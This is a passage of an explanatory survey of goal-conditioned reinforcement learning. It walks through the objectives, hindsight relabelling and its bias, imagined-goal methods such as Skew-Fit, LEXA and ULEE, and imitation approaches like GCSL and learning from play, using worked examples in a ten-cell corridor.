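# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning without hand-written rewards: how it is trained, how it is steered, and where long horizons defeat it

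## Reaching commanded states instead of maximising a reward

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to bring about whichever state of its surroundings a user names. The surroundings may be a maze, a simulated robot or a real robot arm over a table. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes a formula that scores behaviour on one task, and the program learns to score highly. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning needs little or no such formula. The program practises reaching many states, and the user picks one afterwards. The idea goes back to 1993. Researchers have had to work out how such a program learns, how distant a goal it can reach, and how a person tells it what to reach.

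### The ordinary problem

At each time step, an agent observes the state, a full description of the environment, such as a list of joint positions or a camera image. It then chooses an action, such as a torque for each motor, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The rule that picks the action is called the policy. After every action, the agent receives a reward, a number computed by a function that a person wrote beforehand.

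Training aims to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with later ones given less weight. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. The value of a state is the sum the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action in that state, written Q, is the sum the agent can expect if it takes that action first and then follows its policy. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate Q, and then shift the policy towards actions with high estimates.

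The reward function is the weak point of reward maximisation. In *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, d'Oleire Uquillas explains that a reward for a humanoid robot or a dexterous hand often takes extensive engineering for a single task, and that a poor one can produce unintended behaviour.

### The goal as an input

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal-conditioned problem in a form that much recent work shares. It keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and starting-state distribution of standard reinforcement learning, and adds a space of possible goals, a mapping from states to goals, and a distribution from which training draws its goals. The policy π(a | s, g) chooses the action a based on the current state s and the goal g.

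The mapping is the least obvious item. In one maze, the simulated four-legged robot observes 29 numbers, but a user who wants it in a certain corner cares about its position, not the angle of its knees. A mapping that keeps the position and drops the rest turns the goal into a set of states that includes every posture and speed in that corner. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) gives the example of a robot's centre of mass, where any point inside a small sphere around the target counts as success.

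Since g is an input, one network holds the behaviour for every goal, and a new command requires no new training.

### Arriving and staying

"Reach the goal" can mean two things, and most papers maximise one or the other. The first-arrival objective pays γ^T if the agent first meets the goal at step T, and nothing if it never does. The quantity to maximise is the average,

E[γ^T],

which is how *SUN* (2026) writes it for episodes that end at the goal. A bell makes it easier to picture. Suppose that before each step a bell rings with probability 1 − γ and ends the attempt. E[γ^T] is then the probability that the agent arrives before the bell.

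The time-share objective counts every step at the goal, early ones more than late ones:

(1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × P(s_t = g), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the result is a share. It equals the probability that the agent is at the goal when the bell rings.

The time-share objective is defined without a reward, but it equals the value function for a particular reward. At each step, that reward is the probability that the next state is the goal, multiplied by γ(1 − γ). The value is the sum over t of γ^t times the expected reward. Averaging the next-state probability over everything that may happen up to step t gives P(s_{t+1} = g), so the value is (1 − γ) × Σ γ^(t+1) × P(s_{t+1} = g). This is the time-share formula with the counting shifted by one step. It leaves out only the t = 0 term, which is zero if the agent starts somewhere other than the goal.

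*Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) uses this reward with the extra γ. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) omit the γ, which multiplies all values by the same factor, and describe the objective as going to the goal and staying there. They note that their method never estimates this reward, which is used for the analysis, because training can work directly with the probability of future states. Other papers name and scale the same quantity differently. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026), it is the density of the "successor measure", and Q is that density divided by 1 − γ.

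A robot's position is a real number, and the chance of hitting any exact real number is zero. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) points out that, in a continuous environment with some randomness, a reward of 1 for an exact match therefore gives every policy a value of zero, so it cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one. One solution is to use probability density, which is probability per unit of space. Density can be positive at a single point and may exceed 1. For example, a position spread evenly over half a metre has a density of 2 per metre. The other solution is to count everything within a small radius of the goal, but then somebody has to choose the radius and the measure of distance.

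### A corridor of ten cells

The cells are numbered 1 to 10, the agent can move left, move right or stay, and γ is 0.9. The agent is in cell 4 and the commanded state is cell 7, three steps away.

If the agent moves right and then takes the shortest path, it arrives at step 3, and the first-arrival value is 0.9³ = 0.729. If it moves left first, it needs five steps and the value is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so moving right is better. The time-share objective gives the same values if the agent stays in cell 7 once it arrives. For moving right, 0.1 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …) is again 0.729. If the command changes to cell 1, which is also three steps away, the two values swap and the same policy should go left.

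Papers differ on where they start counting steps. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) uses γ^(T−1), which would give 0.81 for three steps. This difference does not change the ranking of actions.

A value combines how likely arrival is with how soon it comes. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.729 can mean certain arrival in three steps, or an 81% chance of arriving at the very next step and no chance afterwards. *SUN* gives a lower bound on the chance of arriving within n steps. Arrivals after step n contribute at most γ^(n+1), so for a value V the chance is at least (V − γ^(n+1)) / (1 − γ^(n+1)), however random the environment is. For V = 0.729 and ten steps, the bound is about 61%.

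The two objectives give different values when the agent does not stop. An agent that runs through cell 7 and ends up in cell 10 has a first-arrival value of 0.729 and a time share of 0.073. Whether the objectives also call for different policies depends on what a goal is. The time share from any starting state equals E[γ^T] multiplied by the time share of an agent that has just arrived. If the goal is one fully described state, the second factor is the same whatever route the agent took, so a policy that maximises the time share also maximises the first-arrival value. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove this for an unlimited time window, assuming that goals and states coincide.

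With a goal mapping, the second factor depends on how the agent arrives. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on first arrival alone. With their largest network, it entered the target region in 100% of episodes but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at the target at full speed and fell over. A robot arm that had to push a cube succeeded in about 90% of episodes by hitting the cube so hard that it slid across the target and out again. When the training objective required 32 consecutive steps in the region, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and stayed for nearly 600 of 1,000 steps.

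*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the difference by assuming that an agent that reaches a goal state stays there whatever actions it takes. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but does not hold for a humanoid.

A deadline can also make the two objectives conflict. In an example from Modirshanechi and colleagues, an agent must cross a river, either by a jump that succeeds 8% of the time or by a slower bridge. If the bridge takes ten steps and a failed jump ends the attempt, then at γ = 0.9 the bridge is worth 0.349 and the jump 0.072. With a deadline of five steps, the bridge is worth nothing and the agent should jump. In a deterministic environment, the shortest path is best under both objectives. Some standard benchmarks are deterministic, so a policy that does well on them may still be wrong for a stochastic environment.

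### The same corridor with a hand-written reward

Suppose an engineer tries to help the agent by giving it a reward of 1 for every step closer to cell 7 and 0 for every step away. The episode ends at the goal. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Walking one cell the wrong way first earns 3.10, because the agent then collects four rewards. The optimal policy is to go to cell 6 and shuttle between cells 5 and 6 for ever, which earns 5.74 and never reaches the goal. Shuttling earns zero under either goal-reaching objective.

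The error is easy to repair here. If each step away is penalised by 1, the shuttle earns 1.47 and the straight walk again earns more. Serris and colleagues trace a more general method to Ng and colleagues in 1999, which gives each state a score (a "potential") and builds the reward from differences in that score. Such a reward guides the agent without changing which policy is best. Somebody still has to supply the score, and mistakes are harder to see in a large system. Serris and colleagues give the example of HIRO, a 2018 system in which one policy sets intermediate states for another to reach. Position dominated the lower policy's reward, so the agent often learned to go to the right place and ignored the rest of the target state, such as its joint angles.

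A shaped reward gives the agent feedback from the first step, while an agent rewarded only at the goal learns nothing from an attempt that misses. The usual solution is hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent did reach as if it had been the goal.

### What people still decide

"Without hand-written rewards" means only that a person no longer writes a scoring function for each task. People still make several decisions that affect both what the policy learns and how well it appears to perform.

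Designers have to choose the goal mapping first, because it also limits what a user can command later. In *OGBench*, a benchmark for learning from fixed datasets, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) avoid this choice by using the full state as the goal, which they argue makes the objective fully unsupervised. That is true of training, but for evaluation each task has its own success criterion and five start-goal pairs, all defined in advance.

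Training also requires choosing which goals the agent practises. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes the goals the agent is ultimately meant to reach from those it trains on, and adapts the training goals to the agent's current ability. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent discovers possible goals by visiting them, because it has no list to draw from.

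Resets get less attention. When an attempt ends, the next one starts from a state that the designer chose. The 2019 paper on distance functions always uses the same starting state, while Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues draw it from a distribution that may depend on the goal. A simulator can reset automatically, but a real robot needs something or someone to carry it back. The designer also decides what ends an attempt. A fall may end it whatever the goal was. Reaching the goal ends it in a maze, but Serris and colleagues note that this doesn't apply to balancing a pole, where the agent has to hold the goal state until time runs out.

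*Imagine Beyond!* (2025) describes its setting as unsupervised but still sets a threshold distance within which the goal counts as reached. A density objective needs no such threshold in theory, but experiments need one to measure success. Wang and colleagues, for example, report how many of 1,000 steps the agent spends near the goal. The humanoid that lunges and falls scores 100% if it only has to reach the goal, but close to nothing if it is scored on time spent nearby, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

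### Online and offline training

In online training the agent gathers its own experience. Wang and colleagues train from scratch, without demonstrations, on the most recent trajectories. If the critic overrates a route, the agent will try it and the new data will correct the error. But the agent learns nothing about places it never reaches.

Offline training uses a fixed dataset, and the agent doesn't act until training is over. Park and colleagues define the task as learning to get from any state to any other in as few steps as possible, using trajectories without reward labels. Whoever collects the data has to do the exploring. If the agent overestimates the value of an action that is missing from the data, training doesn't correct the error, and it may go unnoticed until someone uses the agent.

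Distant goals are difficult in both settings, and the corridor's arithmetic gives an idea of how difficult. The longest task in *OGBench*, a humanoid in a maze, takes about 3,000 steps. At γ = 0.9, the value of a goal that far away is about 10^−137, which is too small for the single-precision numbers that neural networks usually use. At γ = 0.999, the value is about 0.05, and a step in the wrong direction, which adds two steps to the path, lowers it by 0.2%. The critic has to detect that difference to choose the right action.

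## 1993 to 2021: learning from missed goals and choosing goals to practise

A critic can compare two routes to a distant goal only if it has some experience relevant to that goal. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal a user sets, so nearly all its early attempts fail. Researchers first found ways for the agent to learn from these failures, and then ways for it to choose its own goals to practise.

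### One estimate for every pair of states

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced DG-learning (for "distance to goal"), a method for tasks in which the goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot getting a new address after each parcel. DG-learning has no reward function. It keeps a table with an entry DG(s, a, g) for every state s, action a and goal g. Each entry estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from s to g if it takes action a first and the best actions afterwards.

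A companion paper, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the update rule. After action a takes the agent from s to a new state s′, the entry for goal g moves part of the way towards

1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g),

which is the step just taken plus the lowest estimate from the new state. Training an estimate on the estimate for the next state goes by the name of bootstrapping, and most of the methods in this field rely on it.

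An action taken in s leads to s′ whatever the goal is, so Kaelbling updated the entries for all goals after every step. In the corridor of ten cells, an agent that steps from cell 4 to cell 5 on its way to cell 7 also learns something about how to reach cells 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and how not to reach cells 1, 2 and 3. With these updates, DG-learning needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning when the goals kept changing.

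The table's size is a limitation because it grows with the square of the number of states. The corridor, with three actions, needs 300 entries. A grid of 100 by 100 cells with four moves needs 400 million, and every step updates 10,000 of them. A table also can't generalise, so experience with cells 5 and 6 doesn't change the entries for a cell the agent has never visited.

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the table with a neural network V(s, g) that takes the state and the goal as inputs. Neighbouring goals tend to have similar values, just as neighbouring states do, so the network can estimate values for pairs it never saw in training. In the design they relied on most, one network turns the state into a short list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and the dot product of the two lists is the value. They arranged known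 values in a grid, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and worked out which lists would best reproduce the grid. Then they trained the two networks to output those lists. This was about ten times faster than training the networks on the values directly.

The network generalised better when new goals were similar to those it had trained on. In a small grid world with deadly lava, Schaul and colleagues trained it on a random half of the possible goals, and it gave useful values for the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they withheld every goal in the fourth room, and the policy scored only about 24% on goals there, on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is optimal. Even that score depended on the network having met the fourth room's cells as states, though never as goals, and on its using partly shared weights to process states and goals. In the video game Ms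 Pacman, where each pellet was a goal, a network trained on the value functions for 29 pellets produced plausible value maps for five others, but Schaul and colleagues reported no scores for how well the resulting policies played.

In most of these tests, the network copied values from another source. When it had to bootstrap from its own estimates, training was prone to instability. One remedy was to make the network output γ^d, where d is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. First-arrival values in the corridor have the same form, since a goal three steps away is worth 0.9³. With this change, the network generalised well after training on about a quarter of the state-goal pairs, though its behaviour was still not optimal.

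### Why a miss teaches almost nothing

A network that generalises still needs some successes to generalise from. Suppose the agent receives −1 for every step that ends away from the goal and 0 for a step that ends at it. If the agent never reaches the goal, every reward is −1 and, at γ = 0.9, the critic's estimates for all actions drift towards −10. The critic then doesn't favour any action, so the policy stays close to random and the agent keeps missing the goal.

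*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy problem to show how quickly the chance of reaching a goal by luck shrinks as the problem grows. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. There are 2^n possible rows. With 13 bits, an attempt that ignores the target has at best a 1 in 630 chance of hitting it, so a few thousand attempts will include some successes. With 40 bits, the chance is at best about 1 in 27 billion. Encouraging the agent to visit new states doesn't help much, because it could keep finding new states without reaching the target.

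### Hindsight Experience Replay

The solution rests on the same observation as Kaelbling's updates for all goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare it to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot failed, but it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight Experience Replay turns this into a training loop:

1. The agent receives a goal and acts for one episode, with some random variation in its actions.
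2. It stores every step in a buffer, as the state, the action, the next state and the goal.
3. For each step, it stores extra copies in which a state that the agent reached later in the episode replaces the original goal.
4. It recomputes success for each copy, by checking whether the next state satisfies the new goal.
5. It draws a random batch from the buffer, originals and copies together, and updates the critic and the policy.

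Step 5 requires an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. Steps 3 and 4 require the goal mapping because the program has to determine which goal a given state satisfies.

Suppose the agent starts in cell 4 of the corridor and is told to reach cell 7, but wanders to cell 2 because its policy is untrained. The table shows that trajectory after hindsight relabelling changes the goal to cell 2. The last column gives the critic's values after it has replayed the four steps enough times for them to converge.

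| Move | Commanded goal: cell 7 | Hindsight goal: cell 2 | Learned value for cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, 4 to 5 | missed | not yet | 0.656 |
| left, 5 to 4 | missed | not yet | 0.729 |
| left, 4 to 3 | missed | not yet | 0.81 |
| left, 3 to 2 | missed | reached | 0.9 |

None of the four steps succeeds under the commanded goal, but the last one succeeds under the hindsight goal, and bootstrapping carries its value back to the earlier steps. The agent's first move, right from cell 4, was a mistake because cell 2 was on its left. The critic was trained on both moves from cell 4 and rates left at 0.81 and right at 0.656. A program that only imitated the relabelled trajectory would learn to go right from cell 4 half the time.

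The agent has still learned nothing about cell 7, but it gets there by learning easier goals first. The first hindsight goals are states that a random policy reaches by chance. As the agent learns to reach them, its episodes end farther from the start, and those end states become the next hindsight goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because nobody has to arrange the goals in order of difficulty.

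On the bit-flipping problem, a standard Q-learning network solved rows of up to 13 bits, and the same network with hindsight solved rows of up to 50. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extended relabelling to policy-gradient methods, which normally learn only from what the current policy does under its current goal. With 8 bits, methods both with and without hindsight learned excellent policies. The fastest hindsight variant did so more than 400 training batches earlier than those without it, but then deteriorated with further training. Hindsight helped more with 16 bits, where it gave stable learning from comparatively little data.

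The main experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The arm had to push a box to a target on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or lift a box to a target in the air. Each goal was a position for the object, and an episode succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of it, or 20 cm for the puck. Without hindsight, the learning algorithm solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states helped only a little, and only with the puck. With hindsight, the algorithm solved all three almost perfectly.

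The best strategy for choosing replay goals drew four or eight for each step from states reached later in the same episode. Only this strategy came close to solving the sliding task. Drawing goals from the whole of training worked worst. Using more than eight replay goals per step also hurt performance, because the original goals then made up too small a share of the data.

When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the success signal with rewards based on the distance between object and target, the arm failed all three tasks, with or without hindsight. In some runs it learned to leave the box alone, because pushing it the wrong way earned a lower reward than not pushing it. They tried only simple formulas, so a carefully designed reward might still have worked. Hindsight also helped when they trained on a single fixed goal. Kaelbling had expected no such benefit from updating other goals,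 and there is none in a table, because each goal has its own entries. In a neural network, learning about one goal changes the estimates for the others.

The lifting policy also ran on a physical arm, where a separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. It succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in all five. The result is encouraging, but five trials is a very small sample.

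Relabelling cannot teach an arm to lift a box if the arm never picks it up, because no episode ends with the box in the air and so no hindsight goal is airborne. If the arm never touches the box, every hindsight goal is the box's starting position. Andrychowicz and colleagues got round this by starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They also found that training worked without this head start if some of the targets were on the table. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task with no head start and all targets in the air, and plain hindsight replay failed every time. Both of the setups that worked depended on a person arranging the practice so that the arm could achieve useful goals by accident.

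### The bias that relabelling introduces

Andrychowicz and colleagues justify relabelling by pointing out that the goal influences what the agent does but not how the environment responds. This is true of any goal chosen without looking at the outcome, but hindsight chooses the goal because of the outcome. Among the copies that carry goal g, the next states therefore follow a distorted distribution:

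P(s′ | s, a, replay goal g) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × P(g becomes the replay goal | s, a, s′).

The second factor is larger for outcomes that lead to g, so when outcomes are random, the copies over-represent those outcomes. The distortion disappears if an action always has the same outcome, because there is only one s′ to weight.

Suppose cell 4 of the corridor has a spring. A jump lands in cell 7 one time in ten and otherwise in a pit, and the attempt ends either way. When the goal is cell 7, the jump is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the three-step walk is worth 0.729. Early in training, the agent jumps 100 times, with goals spread evenly over the ten cells. Ten of those jumps had cell 7 as their goal, and one of the ten succeeded. But ten of the 100 jumps landed in cell 7, and with four hindsight copies each they add 40 successes. The buffer now holds 50 samples of a jump with cell 7 as the goal,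 and 41 of them succeeded. The critic therefore values the jump at 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.738, which is higher than the value of the walk. Most of the jumps into the pit do nothing to correct this, because they were made with other goals and their hindsight copies have the pit as the goal.

The arm experiments could hardly have revealed the problem, because in the simulation the same action in the same state always has the same result. A real gripper that sometimes drops things is more like the spring, because the same action can lead to different results.

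Choosing goals independently of the outcome, as in Kaelbling's updates, makes the second factor constant and removes the bias. But when success is all-or-nothing, almost all of the copies are misses again. Contrastive critics, developed from 2019 to 2022, learn how often a state follows an action.

### Practising on imagined pictures

In all of this work, the agent had a ready supply of goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues drew the box's targets from a square 30 cm across. Schaul and colleagues write that they "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from". A robot that has only a camera can't avoid this issue, because it has no coordinates for the box, and a random array of pixels is noise that no arrangement of objects on the table could produce.

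It also lacks a test of success. Comparing the current image with the goal image pixel by pixel works badly. Suppose that in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the arm covers 1,500 pixels and a small puck covers 25. If the puck is in the wrong place, 50 pixels are wrong, 25 where it is and 25 where it should be. That count is the same whether the puck is 5 cm or 50 cm from its goal, so it does not indicate which way to push. An arm in the wrong pose can make up to 3,000 pixels wrong. A policy that minimises the pixel difference will therefore match the arm's pose, and can ignore the puck while adding little to the difference.

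Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, used one learned component to supply both the goals and the test of whether they were reached. They first collected images with a random policy and trained a variational autoencoder on them. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short vector, and its decoder network reconstructs the image from that vector. Training also pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution, so a random draw from it usually decodes to a plausible image.

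To practise, the agent draws a random vector z_g and tries to bring about a scene whose encoding z is close to it. The reward is −‖z − z_g‖, the negative distance between the two vectors. The policy and the critic work on vectors, so the agent can practise without generating goal images. For replay, half of the goals are states that the agent reached later in the episode and half are fresh random draws. The random draws are informative because the reward measures the distance to the goal, and they avoid hindsight's bias. As the policy reaches new places, the autoencoder continues to train on the new images. After practice, a user supplies a photograph of the desired scene, and the encoder turns it into a goal vector.

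Nair and colleagues report that the method clearly outperformed earlier ones and was efficient enough to learn manipulation on a real robot from camera images. Replaying with random draws let it learn from substantially less data. Using distances between the vectors of an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks the bell-shaped constraint, often produced no meaningful behaviour.

The system still has a reward, but a network computes it, and no person wrote it for a task. The reward may still measure the wrong thing. The encoder learns by reconstructing pixels, and a small puck contributes little to that objective, so the vectors can retain part of the problem with pixel distance.

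*Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that drawing imagined goals this way assumes every state in the dataset is reachable at any time. If the table held a red cup yesterday and holds a blue one today, the agent may spend today practising for an unreachable goal that includes the red cup.

### Why practice goals cluster, and Skew-Fit

An agent that generates goals from its own past experience also tends to repeat that experience. Suppose a robot arm stands in front of a door, and 90% of its stored images show the door shut. A generative model that fits those images well will propose a shut door as the goal 90% of the time. The robot then mostly tries to keep the door shut, succeeds easily, and stores more images of a shut door. Every stage of training works as designed, but the robot gets very little practice at opening the door.

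Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, start from an objective for the whole practice phase. They maximise the mutual information between the state S in which an attempt ends and the goal G of that attempt:

I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S).

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is large when the goals are varied. The second is small when the final state reveals which goal the agent was pursuing, as it does if the agent reliably reaches its goals. The objective also equals H(S) − H(S | G), so it rewards the agent for reaching many different states when the goal predicts which one it will reach. An agent that reaches many states but ignores its goals scores zero.

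Existing methods for reaching goals already reduce the second term, so Pong and colleagues concentrate on the first. The most varied choice would be to draw goals uniformly from all valid states, but the agent doesn't know which images are valid. It does have N states s_1, …, s_N from its own attempts, and a generative model q that estimates how common each of them is. Skew-Fit resamples the states with weights that favour the rare ones:

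p_skewed(s_n) = q(s_n)^α / (q(s_1)^α + … + q(s_N)^α), with α < 0.

The next generative model trains on the resampled states and proposes the next goals. At α = 0, resampling changes nothing. At α = −1 with an accurate q, common and rare states are sampled equally often, and the split between shut and open doors goes from 90/10 to 50/50 in one round. At α = −0.5, it goes to 75/25, and then to about 63/37 if the robot reaches the goals it sets. The milder setting is useful because q is only an estimate. A state that q wrongly rates as almost impossible would receive an enormous weight, and the agent would spend its time on a model error.

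Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to the uniform distribution over valid states, given unlimited samples and some further conditions. Even with an inexact model, a negative α close enough to zero makes the resampled states more varied than the states the agent visited, provided the model's log-densities correlate positively with the true ones. A more demanding condition is that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as the goals it sets. A robot that can't yet turn the handle violates this condition, because the door stays shut however often the model proposes an open one. The proof therefore assumes a competent policy, and whether policy and goals can improve together has to be tested in experiments.

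In Skew-Fit's most demanding test, a real robot learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours, starting from scratch and with no reward written for the task. The policy's reward is instead based on log q(G | S), which is high when the final state makes the commanded goal easy to identify. Skew-Fit also outperformed a range of earlier methods on simulated tasks with goal images.

Whether goals are uniform depends on how one describes the state. Goals spread evenly over the angles of an arm's joints are not spread evenly over the positions of its hand. A varied set of goals also includes many that no user would ask for, such as most possible images of a kitchen.

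### Goals beyond the agent's past

Skew-Fit favours rare states, but only among those that the agent has visited or that its model of past images can produce. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, separated finding new states from learning to reach them. Their system, LEXA, learns a world model, a network that predicts how the encoded camera image will change in response to actions. Two policies train on the model's predictions. The explorer earns reward for states where several predictors disagree about what will happen next, a sign that the states are unfamiliar. Because it plans with the model, it can seek out states that the robot has never visited. The achiever practises reaching the states shown in images from the growing store of experience.

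LEXA measures success either by the similarity between the encodings of the current and desired states or by an estimate of how many steps separate them, which a network learns from trajectories inside the world model. The step estimate directly addresses the problem of the puck, since a misplaced puck may account for few pixels but takes many actions to move. On a benchmark of 40 goal images in four simulated robot environments, LEXA outperformed earlier unsupervised methods without any training on the test goals, and it reached some goals that required moving several objects in turn.

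### From rare goals to goals of the right difficulty

Rare states are not always useful to practise. A state may be rare because the agent cannot reliably reach it, so attempts yield little, or it may be easy but neglected. Another line of work, which includes Stein Variational Goal Generation, therefore selects goals by difficulty. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) traces this line back to GoalGAN, a 2018 system in which a generative network learned to propose goals of intermediate difficulty. A 2020 method drew candidate goals from visited states and estimated their difficulty from the disagreement among several value networks, which was low for goals that were very easy or very hard. Since 2024, some researchers have instead given the agent one fixed, distant goal throughout training.

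Pappalardo's own method, ULEE, changes what difficulty means. Earlier systems asked how often the agent reaches a goal straight away. ULEE gives the agent several episodes with the same goal and counts only the last K of them:

difficulty = 1 − (expected share of the last K episodes in which the agent reaches the goal).

A goal that the agent misses at first but masters after some exploration therefore counts as easy. Measuring difficulty for every candidate goal would take too many episodes, so a network learns to predict it. A separate search policy earns reward for passing through states with high predicted difficulty. ULEE then picks a training goal at random from the candidates whose predicted difficulty is between two bounds.

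The policy ULEE produces receives its full history of observations, actions and rewards instead of a goal, and uses that history to infer which behaviour is rewarded. Pappalardo argues that goal-conditioned policies excel when the goal is known and resembles the training goals, but are a poor fit when the agent has to discover the task or when no suitable encoding of the goal exists. With ULEE's policy, the user can't command a state directly, and a new task must come with its own reward signal.

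Pappalardo tested ULEE in procedurally generated grid worlds of 13 by 13 cells, divided into four or six rooms, where the agent sees only a 5-by-5 area. The tasks came from two sets of a million, with 100,000 in each held back for evaluation. ULEE explored and adapted better than agents trained from scratch, agents pre-trained with a well-known skill-discovery method, and agents with other curricula. The evidence comes from small symbolic worlds, where success is much easier to check than in a camera image. During training, the goal generator and the success test also had access to the full state, which the policy did not receive.

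People also still chose the goal mapping. ULEE's default mapping counts how many objects of each type are on the grid, and the agent succeeds when the counts match. Combining two objects into a third can satisfy such a goal, but carrying a ball to another room and putting it down can't, because the counts end up the same. An alternative mapping records the agent's position and the exact layout of the grid, so moving the ball counts as reaching a new goal.

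## 2019 to 2022: goal reaching as prediction

Most of the methods described so far train a critic by bootstrapping, so an error in one estimate can spread to every estimate built on it. Supervised learning avoids this because the network learns from recorded answers that don't change as it trains. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers found two ways to turn goal reaching into supervised learning. A network can learn to predict either the action that tends to come before a given later state or the later states that tend to follow a given action. A policy that only predicts actions can choose a common action over a good one, so the field moved towards predicting states.

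### Imitating whatever the agent achieved

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, did away with the critic. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), relabels goals in hindsight and then imitates the result, as if every trajectory were a demonstration of how to reach the states it passed through. Training repeats four steps:

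1. The agent receives a goal and follows its current policy for T steps.
2. For each time t and each later time t + h in the episode, the program forms an example from the state s_t, the action a_t, the later state s_(t+h) as the goal, and the number of steps h.
3. The policy trains on examples from all episodes so far. It maximises log π(a_t | s_t, s_(t+h), h), the log of the probability it gives to the action the agent took.
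4. The updated policy collects the next episode.

An episode of 50 steps yields 1,225 examples. GCSL needs one network, while the version of hindsight replay that Ghosh and colleagues compared it with needs four: a policy, a critic and a slowly changing copy of each.

Treating any trajectory as a good demonstration requires a lenient definition of success. Ghosh and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the agent is at the goal on the last step, and give no credit for arriving sooner. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, a policy that fits the examples perfectly also has the highest possible success rate, provided the data include every action in every situation. If the policy's action probabilities differ from the perfect fit by at most ε, its success rate is less than εT below the highest possible, where T is the number of steps in an attempt.

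The GCSL paper compared the method with hindsight replay and PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, on five simulated tasks. GCSL did much better than either method at pushing an object with a robot arm and at manipulating an object with a robotic hand, while PPO was slightly better at opening a door. GCSL's results also varied less than those of hindsight replay across nine combinations of network size and training frequency. But in a 2025 comparison, Wang and colleagues found that GCSL and a closely related imitation method never succeeded in some environments, although both were of some use for arm tasks.

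### Learning from play

Imitation can also start from human data. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) had people control a simulated robot arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. The operators had no assigned tasks and did whatever they were curious about. The training program cuts random windows from the recording, treats the last observation in each window as the goal, and trains a policy to reproduce the actions that led there.

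People playing tend to press buttons and open drawers, which a random policy rarely does. For the same collection time, their play covered 4.2 times as many regions of the interaction space as expert demonstrations of 18 tasks, and 14.4 times as many as random exploration.

Play also contains many ways of doing the same thing. An operator who wants a ball in a cup can place it, toss it or bounce it, and a policy that blends these actions may do none of them properly. Lynch and colleagues therefore added a "latent plan", a short vector that describes how the operator reached the goal. During training, one network computes this vector from the whole window, while another learns to predict it from the first and last observations alone. The policy receives the vector along with the current state and the goal. At test time, the second network produces a plan, which the policy follows for 32 steps,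 or about a second, before the network produces another.

A single policy trained on play succeeded in 85.5% of trials across the 18 tasks. Eighteen specialist policies, each trained on 100 expert demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. A policy trained on only 30 minutes of play reached 71.8%, while the expert demonstrations totaled about 90 minutes. In these comparisons, all the policies received the exact positions of the objects rather than camera images, and they were tested at the same desk used for the play. The operators also did the exploring, so the result is little evidence of how well an agent would discover drawers and buttons for itself.

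### Detours, missing routes and luck

A policy trained by imitation copies detours. In the earlier hindsight example, the agent first went right from cell 4 on its way to cell 2. Telling the policy how many steps remain lets it distinguish that mistake from the later, correct move, because the agent went right when four steps remained and left when two remained. But the policy still takes the detour if the user allows four steps.

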